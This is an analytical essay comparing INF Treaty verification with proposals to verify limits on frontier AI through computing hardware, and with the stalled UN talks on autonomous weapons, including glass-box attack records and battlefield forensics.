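# Computing power as a way to verify limits on advanced AI, and why autonomous weapons had no equivalent

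## What makes an arms agreement verifiable

Verification is how one party to an arms agreement checks whether another is keeping it. The party that checks is the verifier, and the party it checks is the inspected state. In a treaty between two rivals, each side is usually both. Researchers have proposed such agreements for the most capable AI systems, and many of the proposals would limit compute, which means the computing power used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, for more than a decade without agreeing on binding rules. One explanation for why the prospects differ is that a verifier could see computing hardware but not autonomy.

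Many arms agreements work with little verification. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre point out that the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines require no formal inspections, and that the ban on blinding lasers is based on the laser's purpose and sets no limit on its power. They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. With such weapons, a state can tolerate some doubt about whether others are complying. But a government that gave up a weapon that might decide a war could lose badly if its rival cheated, so it wants evidence of whether the rival is complying early enough to react.

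A state can gather some of that evidence without the other side's help, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties of the 1970s relied on them. Treaties can also protect them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reviews 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and finds ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's national technical means and seven that forbid concealment. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties. But satellites cannot see inside closed containers, which became a practical problem in the 1980s.

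### The INF Treaty as a worked case

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated 2,692 of them, according to the U.S. State Department's official history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The main missile in dispute was the Soviet SS-20, which had a mobile launcher and carried three warheads.

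The Soviet Union also had the SS-25, a newer missile with one warhead, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the treaty. It too was mobile, and it travelled in a sealed canister. Soviet commanders planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a canister at such a base might hide a banned SS-20.

Inspectors could tell one warhead from three without opening the canister, because warheads give off fast neutrons and three produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team went to one Soviet base of each kind and measured the neutrons coming through the canisters, while Soviet escorts confirmed the figures. These readings became the benchmark. At later inspections the team set up its detectors outside each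 canister and compared the new reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by no more than 50 percent, the missile passed. If they differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister and show its contents. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened.

Factories raised the same difficulty. The treaty let the United States monitor, for up to 13 years, the gates of any Soviet plant that made a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned one. (Some later accounts, including Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, describe the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 as identical, which is a stronger claim than the State Department makes.) Thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén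 and colleagues recount, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah.

The neutron reading is an example of a physical marker, a feature that an outsider can observe or measure and that separates what a rule forbids from what it allows. The treaty banned missiles by their range, which a neutron detector cannot measure. The number of warheads served as a proxy because the two missiles that might plausibly be in the canister differed on that point. The proxy could fail, since an SS-20 with a single warhead would presumably have passed the neutron test, but the random opening gave some protection against that. A limit on compute would also rest on a proxy, since governments worry about what an AI system can do, and compute is only one of the things that determine it.

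### What the verifier learns besides compliance

Inspectors who get close enough to a weapon to verify compliance may also learn how to defeat it, or learn other secrets that an adversary could exploit. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, regard this transparency-security tradeoff as an important obstacle to arms control in general.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a dispute over inspections in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground, but inspectors could also spy. The two governments had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed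 later that year did not cover underground tests.

The INF negotiators managed the tradeoff by restricting inspections, as set out in the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Inspectors examined SS-25 canisters only from outside, unless one had to be opened. Soviet escorts checked the inspectors' equipment on arrival, watched them use it and took any photographs themselves. A team at a missile base could have at most ten members and normally had to finish within 24 hours. A neutron count suited these limits because it gave the Americans the one fact they needed and presumably revealed little about how the warheads worked. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, radiation detection was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.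 The protocol also barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, which protected Soviet secrets from third countries but not from the US government.

How severe the tradeoff is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily a verifier can tell forbidden or military uses from permitted or civilian ones. It depends on an item's size and shape, and on how quickly a state can turn a permitted item into a forbidden one, since a fast conversion leaves a verifier little time to notice. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When distinguishability is low, a verifier asks for more access, and high integration makes that access riskier to grant because an inspector who comes to look at one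 thing will see many others.

Their contrast between missile silos and biotechnology, which Daley takes up, illustrates both properties. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, so states can do much of the checking by satellite. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley attributes this only partly to the technology. Negotiators also disagreed over export controls, commercial confidentiality and research on biological defence, but the nature of the technology made each of those disputes harder to settle.

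The two properties do not always occur together. Enrichment plants can supply reactors or bombs, so civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from military ones, but relatively few industries use the technology and states have been able to let inspectors in. Ships are in use everywhere, but a warship is easy to recognise from a distance, so a verifier can count warships without going aboard. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, the hopeless case is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and in use everywhere, because the verifier needs deep access and the inspected state has the most to lose by giving it. The scheme assumes that the states want an agreement and does not try to explain why.

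### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. A remotely operated weapon also has no crew aboard, but a person commands each attack from a distance. The same drone can be either, depending on its software, which is the main reason outsiders have trouble telling the two apart.

Governments have been slow to agree even on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), included a draft definition in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). It covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript,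 Turkey said when the group finished its work in September 2026 that it took the definition as descriptive only.

The convention is a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, first in informal expert meetings and then in a formal group they set up in 2016, according to the UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, as summarized in Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*. Going further has been difficult because the convention works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. By September 2026, 76 states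 supported negotiations, and 70 of them were voting members of the convention, a majority of its parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia said the same month that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. At the conference itself, in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the members settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left open whether the instrument will be binding, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, regards as a victory for Russia and the United States.

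Two military powers resisted binding rules, and the procedure allowed them to hold up everyone else. That would be enough to explain why the talks stalled, even if autonomy were as easy to detect as a missile silo. It is a simpler explanation than the lack of a physical marker, though both could be true, since a state may resist a rule partly because it doubts it could catch a rival breaking it.

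### How AI models use compute

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. The developer sets them through training, which starts with random values. Software splits text into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The software measures the error in each prediction and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. The finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

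All of this is arithmetic. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and engineers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a model with one trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (In many recent models only some of the parameters are active for any given token, and only those count.) Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, and developers use specialised chips that do many such operations in parallel. One of them, Nvidia's H100, can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and might manage 40 percent of that in a large run. A single H100 would need about 9,500 years for the example. With 35,000 of them it would take around 100 days. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents: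 a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two.

During training, the chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them close together in a data center. A data center is a building or group of buildings that supplies thousands of chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change its parameters. It takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes around 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, some sixty billion times less than the training run. A handful of chips can do it, but a service that gave a billion such answers a day would use as much compute in two months as the training run did. The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Training is also not the only way to make a system more capable. Daley notes that reasoning models, which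 work through a problem at length before they answer, can gain new abilities from extra compute at the time of use.

Even so, Daley considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward verifiable limit. Such a limit would normally be a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. In Daley's test case, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set size without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring.

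A large cluster of chips is hard to classify by Vaynman and Volpe's two properties. From outside it resembles the silo, since it is a big fixed installation that draws a lot of power. Inside it is more like the fermenter, because the same machines may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. A model's parameters give no outward sign of what the model will do, but the computing behind them leaves a measurable footprint, as Help Net Security observes. INF inspectors relied on a comparable footprint when they measured neutrons, and it was good enough for two governments that distrusted each other. The question is whether compute supplies the physical marker that autonomy lacked.

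## Whether autonomy in a weapon can be verified

The software on a remotely operated drone may already find, track and rank possible targets and guide the weapon in, so that a person only has to give the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that making such a system fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote the working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of researchers who favour a ban. If a drone lacks such software but has good sensors and a general-purpose computer, its owner might be able to install it.

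Some experts conclude from this that nobody can verify limits on autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann agree that an inspector has almost no chance of showing in advance that a weapon cannot attack by itself. But they think a treaty body could check afterwards whether a person had controlled each attack.

### Why inspectors cannot settle it in advance

To confirm that a drone needs a human command, an inspector would have to read its control software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to regard that as much too intrusive. The code could show an adversary how the weapon recognises its targets, and therefore how to deceive it. Reading only part of the code wouldn't be enough, since the forbidden function might be in the rest. Full access might not be enough either, because machine learning produces software that even very good engineers cannot decipher, as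 Mittelsteadt (2021) notes in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Even if a government allowed the inspection and its drone passed, it could load different software as soon as the inspectors left. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, calls this the software update problem, citing Scharre and Lamberth. The INF inspectors did not have this problem. A missile that passed the neutron test still had one warhead later that day, and to replace it with an SS-20 the Soviet Union would have had to move another large missile onto the base. Converting a drone might take about as long as a file transfer, and a state could convert a whole fleet at once. A treaty could hardly forbid updates altogether, because armed forces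 rely on them and may issue them often.

Gubrud and Altmann see one weakness in this argument. A military that wanted to depend on autonomous attacks would first have to develop and test them extensively, and they think large-scale testing would be hard to hide. Watching for such tests would probably help catch a state that needs whole swarms to work on the first day of a war. It would help less if observers can't tell a test of autonomous attack from a test of permitted navigation software, or if the state can test in simulation or in a war it is already fighting.

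The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, concluded in a passage quoted by Altmann that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for technical ways to change that. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, is less categorical. It treats verification as one of several conditions that make an agreement feasible. States also need a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, the practical ability to respect it in wartime, and preferably a small number of countries that have to agree. Autonomous weapons also do poorly on this last condition, since around 40 countries already have armed drones, by Altmann's count.

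Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, today and after five years of serious effort. They rated verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and "limited" after five years, while the rating for rules on data-center computing went from "no" to "yes". These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they used a deliberately strict method. They concentrate on technical checks a rival could carry out directly and at scale, and give little space to measures that depend on personnel, procedures or institutions. They also chose weapons as their example of a mobile device because they expected the tradeoff between transparency and security to be worst there.

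### Inspecting hardware instead of code

Mittelsteadt thinks the pessimists are wrong to treat a weapon as one indivisible program. A drone's subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapons release, often run separate software. Mittelsteadt proposes that states open to inspectors only the subsystems that matter to the rule, as "verification zones". Inspectors would assume that AI might control anything in the closed subsystems.

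If the rule were that a person must order each attack, the weapons-release subsystem would be open to inspectors. They would look for AI inside it and then trace every connection through which it can receive instructions. The drone would pass inspection if an order to fire could come only from a human operator through an open channel, and fail if the order could come from a closed zone, where AI might have issued it. A small program at the subsystem's entrance, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, could filter these instructions. For example, it might accept a target's coordinates from the navigation system but block any order to fire from the same source. Inspectors would then need to understand the checkpoint's code, which could be short, but would not have to examine most of the drone's software.

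Mittelsteadt concedes that the subsystems of current weapons are closely interconnected, so states would probably have to introduce the zones gradually as they design new models. Mittelsteadt also concedes that checkpoints might slow a weapon down. Harack and colleagues, who consider a similar inspection, point out that a state could get around it by having an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire over the link that a human operator would normally use. The inspectors would have shown only that the drone's own computer cannot fire. That would still be useful, because the drone would depend on a connection that an enemy might jam, although some drones now avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable.

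A less intrusive inspection would examine only the hardware, not the code. AI software runs best on chips that do many calculations in parallel, use less precise numbers and have fast access to memory. If the weapons-release subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, Mittelsteadt reasons, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this check only as a first pass, because ordinary processors can run AI too, though often more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone.

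Harack and colleagues consider a broader version of this idea, in which a state would show that a weapon's computing power, memory, internal data connections or electricity supply are too limited for full autonomy. On-board computing power would then serve as a physical marker, as the number of warheads did in the INF inspections.

An autonomous attack may need very little computing power. A small program that recognises objects in video uses roughly 10¹⁰ operations per image, or 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second at 30 images a second. That is about one three-thousandth of what an H100 can do, and a smartphone can manage it. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A weapon that could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer would need more computing power than these simple systems, so a limit on computing power might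 rule out the autonomous weapons that distinguish targets better and still allow cruder ones.

Remotely operated drones can also use fast chips, for example to navigate without GPS or to home in on a target that a person has chosen. A ceiling on computing power low enough to rule out autonomy would take those functions away from permitted weapons too, and negotiators would have to lower it whenever recognition software became more efficient. Mittelsteadt replies that large military systems have to react very fast, so they will need AI chips, and that an autonomous weapon too slow to be dangerous is not a concern. That is plausible for a large aircraft that costs millions of dollars, but much less convincing for cheap drones, which can be slow and still kill people.

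Mittelsteadt suggests using cryptographic hashes to solve the update problem, which none of these inspections solves. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. One common function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find a second file with the same string. After an inspection, the verifier would keep the hash of the approved software. Inspectors would compute the hash again at a later visit, and if it differed, they would know that someone had changed the software, without having seen any of the code.

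Mittelsteadt also proposes attaching a sensor that measures the electromagnetic radiation a computer gives off as it runs. The sensor would learn the drone's normal pattern and report any departure from it. In tests, researchers funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a similar technique to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But the radiation changes as circuits age, and power lines or jammers can interfere with it. An AI model that processes different images on every flight may not have a stable pattern.

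Hashes and radiation sensors can show that a weapon's software has changed, but legitimate updates also change it. Unless inspectors returned after each update, they would soon be comparing the weapon with an outdated version.

Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious arrangement. The two states would first establish that an AI model obeys the rules, then load it onto the weapon in a facility they both monitor. The weapon's chip would encrypt the model with its own key, and tampering would destroy that key. The chip could later produce a fingerprint of the model for inspectors to compare with that of the approved model. Inspectors might be able to do this even with wreckage. The researchers know of nobody who has built the necessary hardware or facilities. They estimate very roughly that building them might take several years of focused work, and they are unsure whether it is feasible.

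### Checking each attack afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann want a treaty that bans states from developing, possessing or using autonomous weapons. They don't expect anyone to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, so they would instead verify another obligation in the treaty, that an accountable person selects each target and orders each attack. The scheme described below includes some details that Altmann added later.

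1. The operator's console records the attack. The record includes the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. It runs from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to fire.
2. A tamper-proof device at the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a glass box, because everyone may know how it works. The record itself stays with the state.
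3. A glass box on the weapon detects the launch of a missile or the firing of a gun. It stores the time of the event and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon, whose glass box stores them too.
5. Inspectors from the treaty body periodically collect the hashes and times from the console and the weapon.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body asks for the original records of certain attacks. It computes their hashes and compares them with the ones it collected.

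If the state has altered a record in the meantime, the hashes won't match. The time at the console must be earlier than the time at the weapon, or the operator's command could not have caused the shot. The console's hash in the weapon's glass box is evidence that the two were in contact. Anyone who broke into the treaty body's archive would find only hashes, which don't reveal the records themselves. For a weapon that destroys itself in the attack, Altmann suggests sending its data to the console just beforehand and computing both hashes there.

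The treaty body could check attacks chosen at random or those that raise suspicion. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used. But the scheme has not been worked out in detail, and eleven years after the original paper Altmann was still calling for development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

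A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and aim only for a trail of evidence that is difficult to forge. A state might also keep some drones off the treaty body's register and give them no glass boxes. An operator who approved every target the software proposed, without properly examining any of them, would still leave a record that appeared compliant. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands doesn't show how carefully that person considered the target.

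The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was a group of researchers who advised policymakers. Its *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019) gives a short overview of the difficulties of verification and possible solutions, but does not propose a verification system. Harack and colleagues refer readers to the panel for the technical and operational difficulties of demonstrating human control, and for its concerns about schemes in which a state hands over its records after the event.

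The researchers also raise practical objections. A weapon that operates by itself for months might not be able to store all the data. A state could keep the data at a military facility instead, but then other governments might doubt that it was the weapon's real data. If each weapon transmitted its hashes separately, an adversary could count the weapons, although sending the hashes in daily or weekly bundles would prevent this. The researchers' main concern is the last step, examining the original data. Human examiners would inevitably learn things about the state's operations, personnel and equipment that they did not need to know. A computer could examine the data in secret only if programmers could turn legal requirements into precise tests, which the researchers expect to be extremely difficult. Waiting longer to disclose the data is safer for the state that owns the weapon, but it makes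 other states less likely to trust the system.

A check made months after an attack also comes too late to help a government respond to a surprise offensive, though it could still help establish who broke the rules and deter some misuse. Gubrud and Altmann seem to accept this limit, since they consider their measures sufficient for weapons that target people and nonstrategic military objects but say that matters of strategic concern may need something stronger. So the scheme is better suited to protecting civilians than to reassuring a government that fears a sudden defeat.

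### Evidence from the battlefield

Kallenborn also favours checking after the fact, but relies on evidence that investigators could gather without the owner's cooperation. Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, and lose many of them. Investigators can collect the wreckage and examine its flight logs, images, software and components. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the parts of captured drones to their origins.

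A drone that had no means of receiving remote commands very probably operated autonomously. The presence of a receiver does not show that a person was in control, since an autonomous weapon may have one too. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip strong evidence against autonomy, though Mittelsteadt's point about ordinary processors weakens that inference for small drones. The presence of an AI chip proves little, because the drone may use it only to steer towards a target that a person selected.

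Behaviour in combat can also suggest that a weapon is autonomous. Sensors might record reactions faster than any human's, and hundreds of drones that adapt together to events are unlikely to each have an operator. But drones that follow preset GPS routes can look coordinated without choosing any targets. Intercepted orders, military doctrine and training programmes could provide further evidence.

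Military drones are harder to examine than commercial ones. Investigators have reference copies of the software for many commercial models but usually not for military ones, which may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Kallenborn therefore expects forensics to produce useful clues rather than proof. The best-known case is still in dispute. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it. Nobody disputed the capability, but that did not establish whether it had been used in Libya. Gubrud and Altmann's records would provide the missing evidence.

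The two methods would work better together. Under a treaty that required glass boxes, the wreckage of an armed drone without one would itself be evidence of a violation, and investigators wouldn't need to decipher its software. Hiding unregistered drones would then be risky for any state that expected to lose some in combat, but much less risky for a state that kept them in storage for the opening days of a war.

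### How the choice of rule affects what inspectors can see

Autonomy is hard to observe partly because of where advocates of a ban have drawn the line. Gubrud and Altmann say that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify. Most such vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from piloted ones. If unarmed drones remained legal, inspectors could check for the outward signs of an armed drone that Altmann lists: bomb bays, guns, or attachment points for weapons under the wings or fuselage. They could also visit bases and observe manoeuvres, as European states did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

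Extending a ban on autonomous weapons to remotely operated ones makes it broader, which gives inspectors a physical marker to look for. The INF Treaty worked the same way. It banned missiles of the specified ranges whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional, so inspectors did not have to determine which kind a missile carried. The two governments gave up some conventional weapons in exchange for a rule they could check.

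Altmann would have preferred a complete ban on armed drones, for security as well as verification, but thinks the opportunity has passed because too many countries have them and will not give them up soon. A ban would also be harder to verify today than it looked in 2013. Soldiers now attach explosives to small commercial drones, which have no bomb bays, and they can remove the explosives before an inspector arrives.

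Governments in the UN talks have moved towards a rule that is even harder to verify. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has as its central requirement "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It prohibits only those autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and sets conditions for using the rest. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. If a record showed no human command for a particular attack, the attack would violate the rule that Gubrud and Altmann propose, but not necessarily this one.

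Some of the draft's conditions would be easier to check than its general standard. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. A weapon could record all of these, and hashes could protect the records, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. Lawyers would have to decide whether a commander's judgment suited the context, and they could disagree even with a complete record.

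### Whether unverifiability stalled the talks

Several researchers partly blame the slow progress on the lack of verification. Mittelsteadt writes that discussion of AI arms control has sputtered in part because nobody has had practical ways to check compliance. Kallenborn calls the difficulty of verification a major obstacle to restrictions. Neither supports this with evidence of what governments said in the negotiations.

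Altmann, who followed the talks, had a different impression. Verification had been prominent in earlier arms control debates, and Altmann found it striking that it was not yet prominent in this one. The draft text of December 2025 fits that observation, because it has no verification clause and provides for no inspections, declarations of weapons or treaty body. Under the draft, states should review the legality of their own weapons and of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. They must have internal procedures for investigating incidents. The draft encourages them to exchange information about legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

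The experts revised the text again. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft from June 2026 and a final report, which the group adopted on 4 September. A few days later, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized the agreed elements for delegates. According to the UN transcript, these were a characterization of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility and accountability. The chair did not mention verification. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, but it did not say that any of them concerned verification.

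The omission might mean that verification didn't matter to these governments, or that they had given up on it before they began, but it may also reflect the forum they were using. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons belongs to humanitarian law, where treaties often leave compliance to the states themselves. Gubrud and Altmann point out that its bans on blinding lasers and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect have no compliance measures, and that states regularly respect them. Diplomats working from those precedents would have had little reason to draft inspection rules, even if inspection had been easy.

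The delegations' statements also suggest that verification was not the main obstacle to binding rules. In a CCW working paper (2025), a group of states that favoured negotiations called the draft a sufficient basis for them, even though it had no verification clause. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots, November 2026) counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. Opponents gave other reasons. Russia said that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and other protected people, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States has also argued that existing law is enough. A reliable way to detect autonomy would not have answered any of these arguments.

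Governments don't always give their real reasons, and a state that expected its rivals to cheat might prefer to say that existing law is adequate. But the lack of verification would have given such a state an easy and respectable objection. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used it as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. Russia apparently didn't raise this objection, which suggests that it wanted to keep the weapons. That would fit Scharre and Lamberth's finding that states are reluctant to give up weapons they value highly.

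The lack of a way to verify a ban is therefore a poor explanation for why the talks stalled, but it could still prevent an agreement if the major powers changed their minds. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Verification was one of the main disputes before the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, even though that treaty had a worldwide network of seismometers to detect tests. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would have to tell senators that they might not learn of a violation until months after it happened.

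## The case that compute gives AI agreements a physical basis

Nobody can yet tell what a frontier AI model will do by examining it. Techniques for studying a model's inner workings are inadequate for that purpose, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Inspecting a model would therefore be little more useful than inspecting a drone's software. The Board considers computing hardware one of the most promising things to verify instead. A state may be able to make a drone autonomous with the computer already on board, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.

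### Why compute and not data or algorithms

The Board argues that frontier AI requires compute, that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few companies control it. Much of this reasoning goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

Compute is currently necessary for advanced AI because developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more of it. The amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes several institutions that would all depend on controlling chips. Belfield concedes that they would be much less attractive if extra compute stopped improving models, if algorithms improved significantly or if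 training across many sites became practical.

Compute is detectable because the chips take up space and draw power. A large AI data center can cover several football fields, though a state might hide one underground or inside another industrial site.

Excludability means that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. A developer has to own chips or rent time on them, and the owner can cut a customer off. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily share it. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Excludability helps with enforcement more than with verification, because it would let states withhold chips from a country that broke the rules. The Board notes that excludability also makes compute contentious, since some countries already restrict exports of AI hardware.

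Inspectors can measure compute by counting chips, because each type of chip has a known speed. Nobody has a comparable measure of how talented a country's researchers are.

Sastry and colleagues rated what goes into AI training, and the model that comes out, on four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
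| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are relative judgments. They are a good reason for a verifier to start with compute, but even if compute is easier to check than anything else, it could still be too hard to check when a state is determined to evade verification.

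### Counting chips along the supply chain

Inspectors could search for data centers or track chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on the chips, because few companies make them and secret data centers may be difficult to find. If inspectors knew how many chips had left the factories, they would know how many they had to account for.

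The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. An older overview by MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, puts the price of a machine at more than $150 million and the time to build one at 18 months. Inspectors could record where each machine is, which ASML presumably knows already. They would then know a country's capacity for advanced manufacturing, but not how many AI chips it makes. Some analysts also think factories could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

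The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Board. It prints them on silicon discs called wafers. Inspectors could count the wafers, and Epoch AI already estimates the number from TSMC's revenue. But most advanced wafers are used for other products, such as phone processors, which come from the same factories. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took only about 12 percent of advanced chip production in 2025.

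An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data beside the processor. Epoch AI lists three makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory and the processor in a step called advanced packaging. The same four designers took more than 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025. Memory and packaging plants are therefore better places to count AI chips than the wafer factories, because nearly all their output goes into AI chips.

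Inspectors can also check the number of chips against the number of memory stacks. The standard data-center version of the H100 has five working stacks, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If a manufacturer declared 100,000 of these chips but had taken delivery of a million stacks, the chips would account for only 500,000, and inspectors would want to know what happened to the rest.

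Outsiders already make a rough count of finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that manufacturers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Epoch AI also found that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

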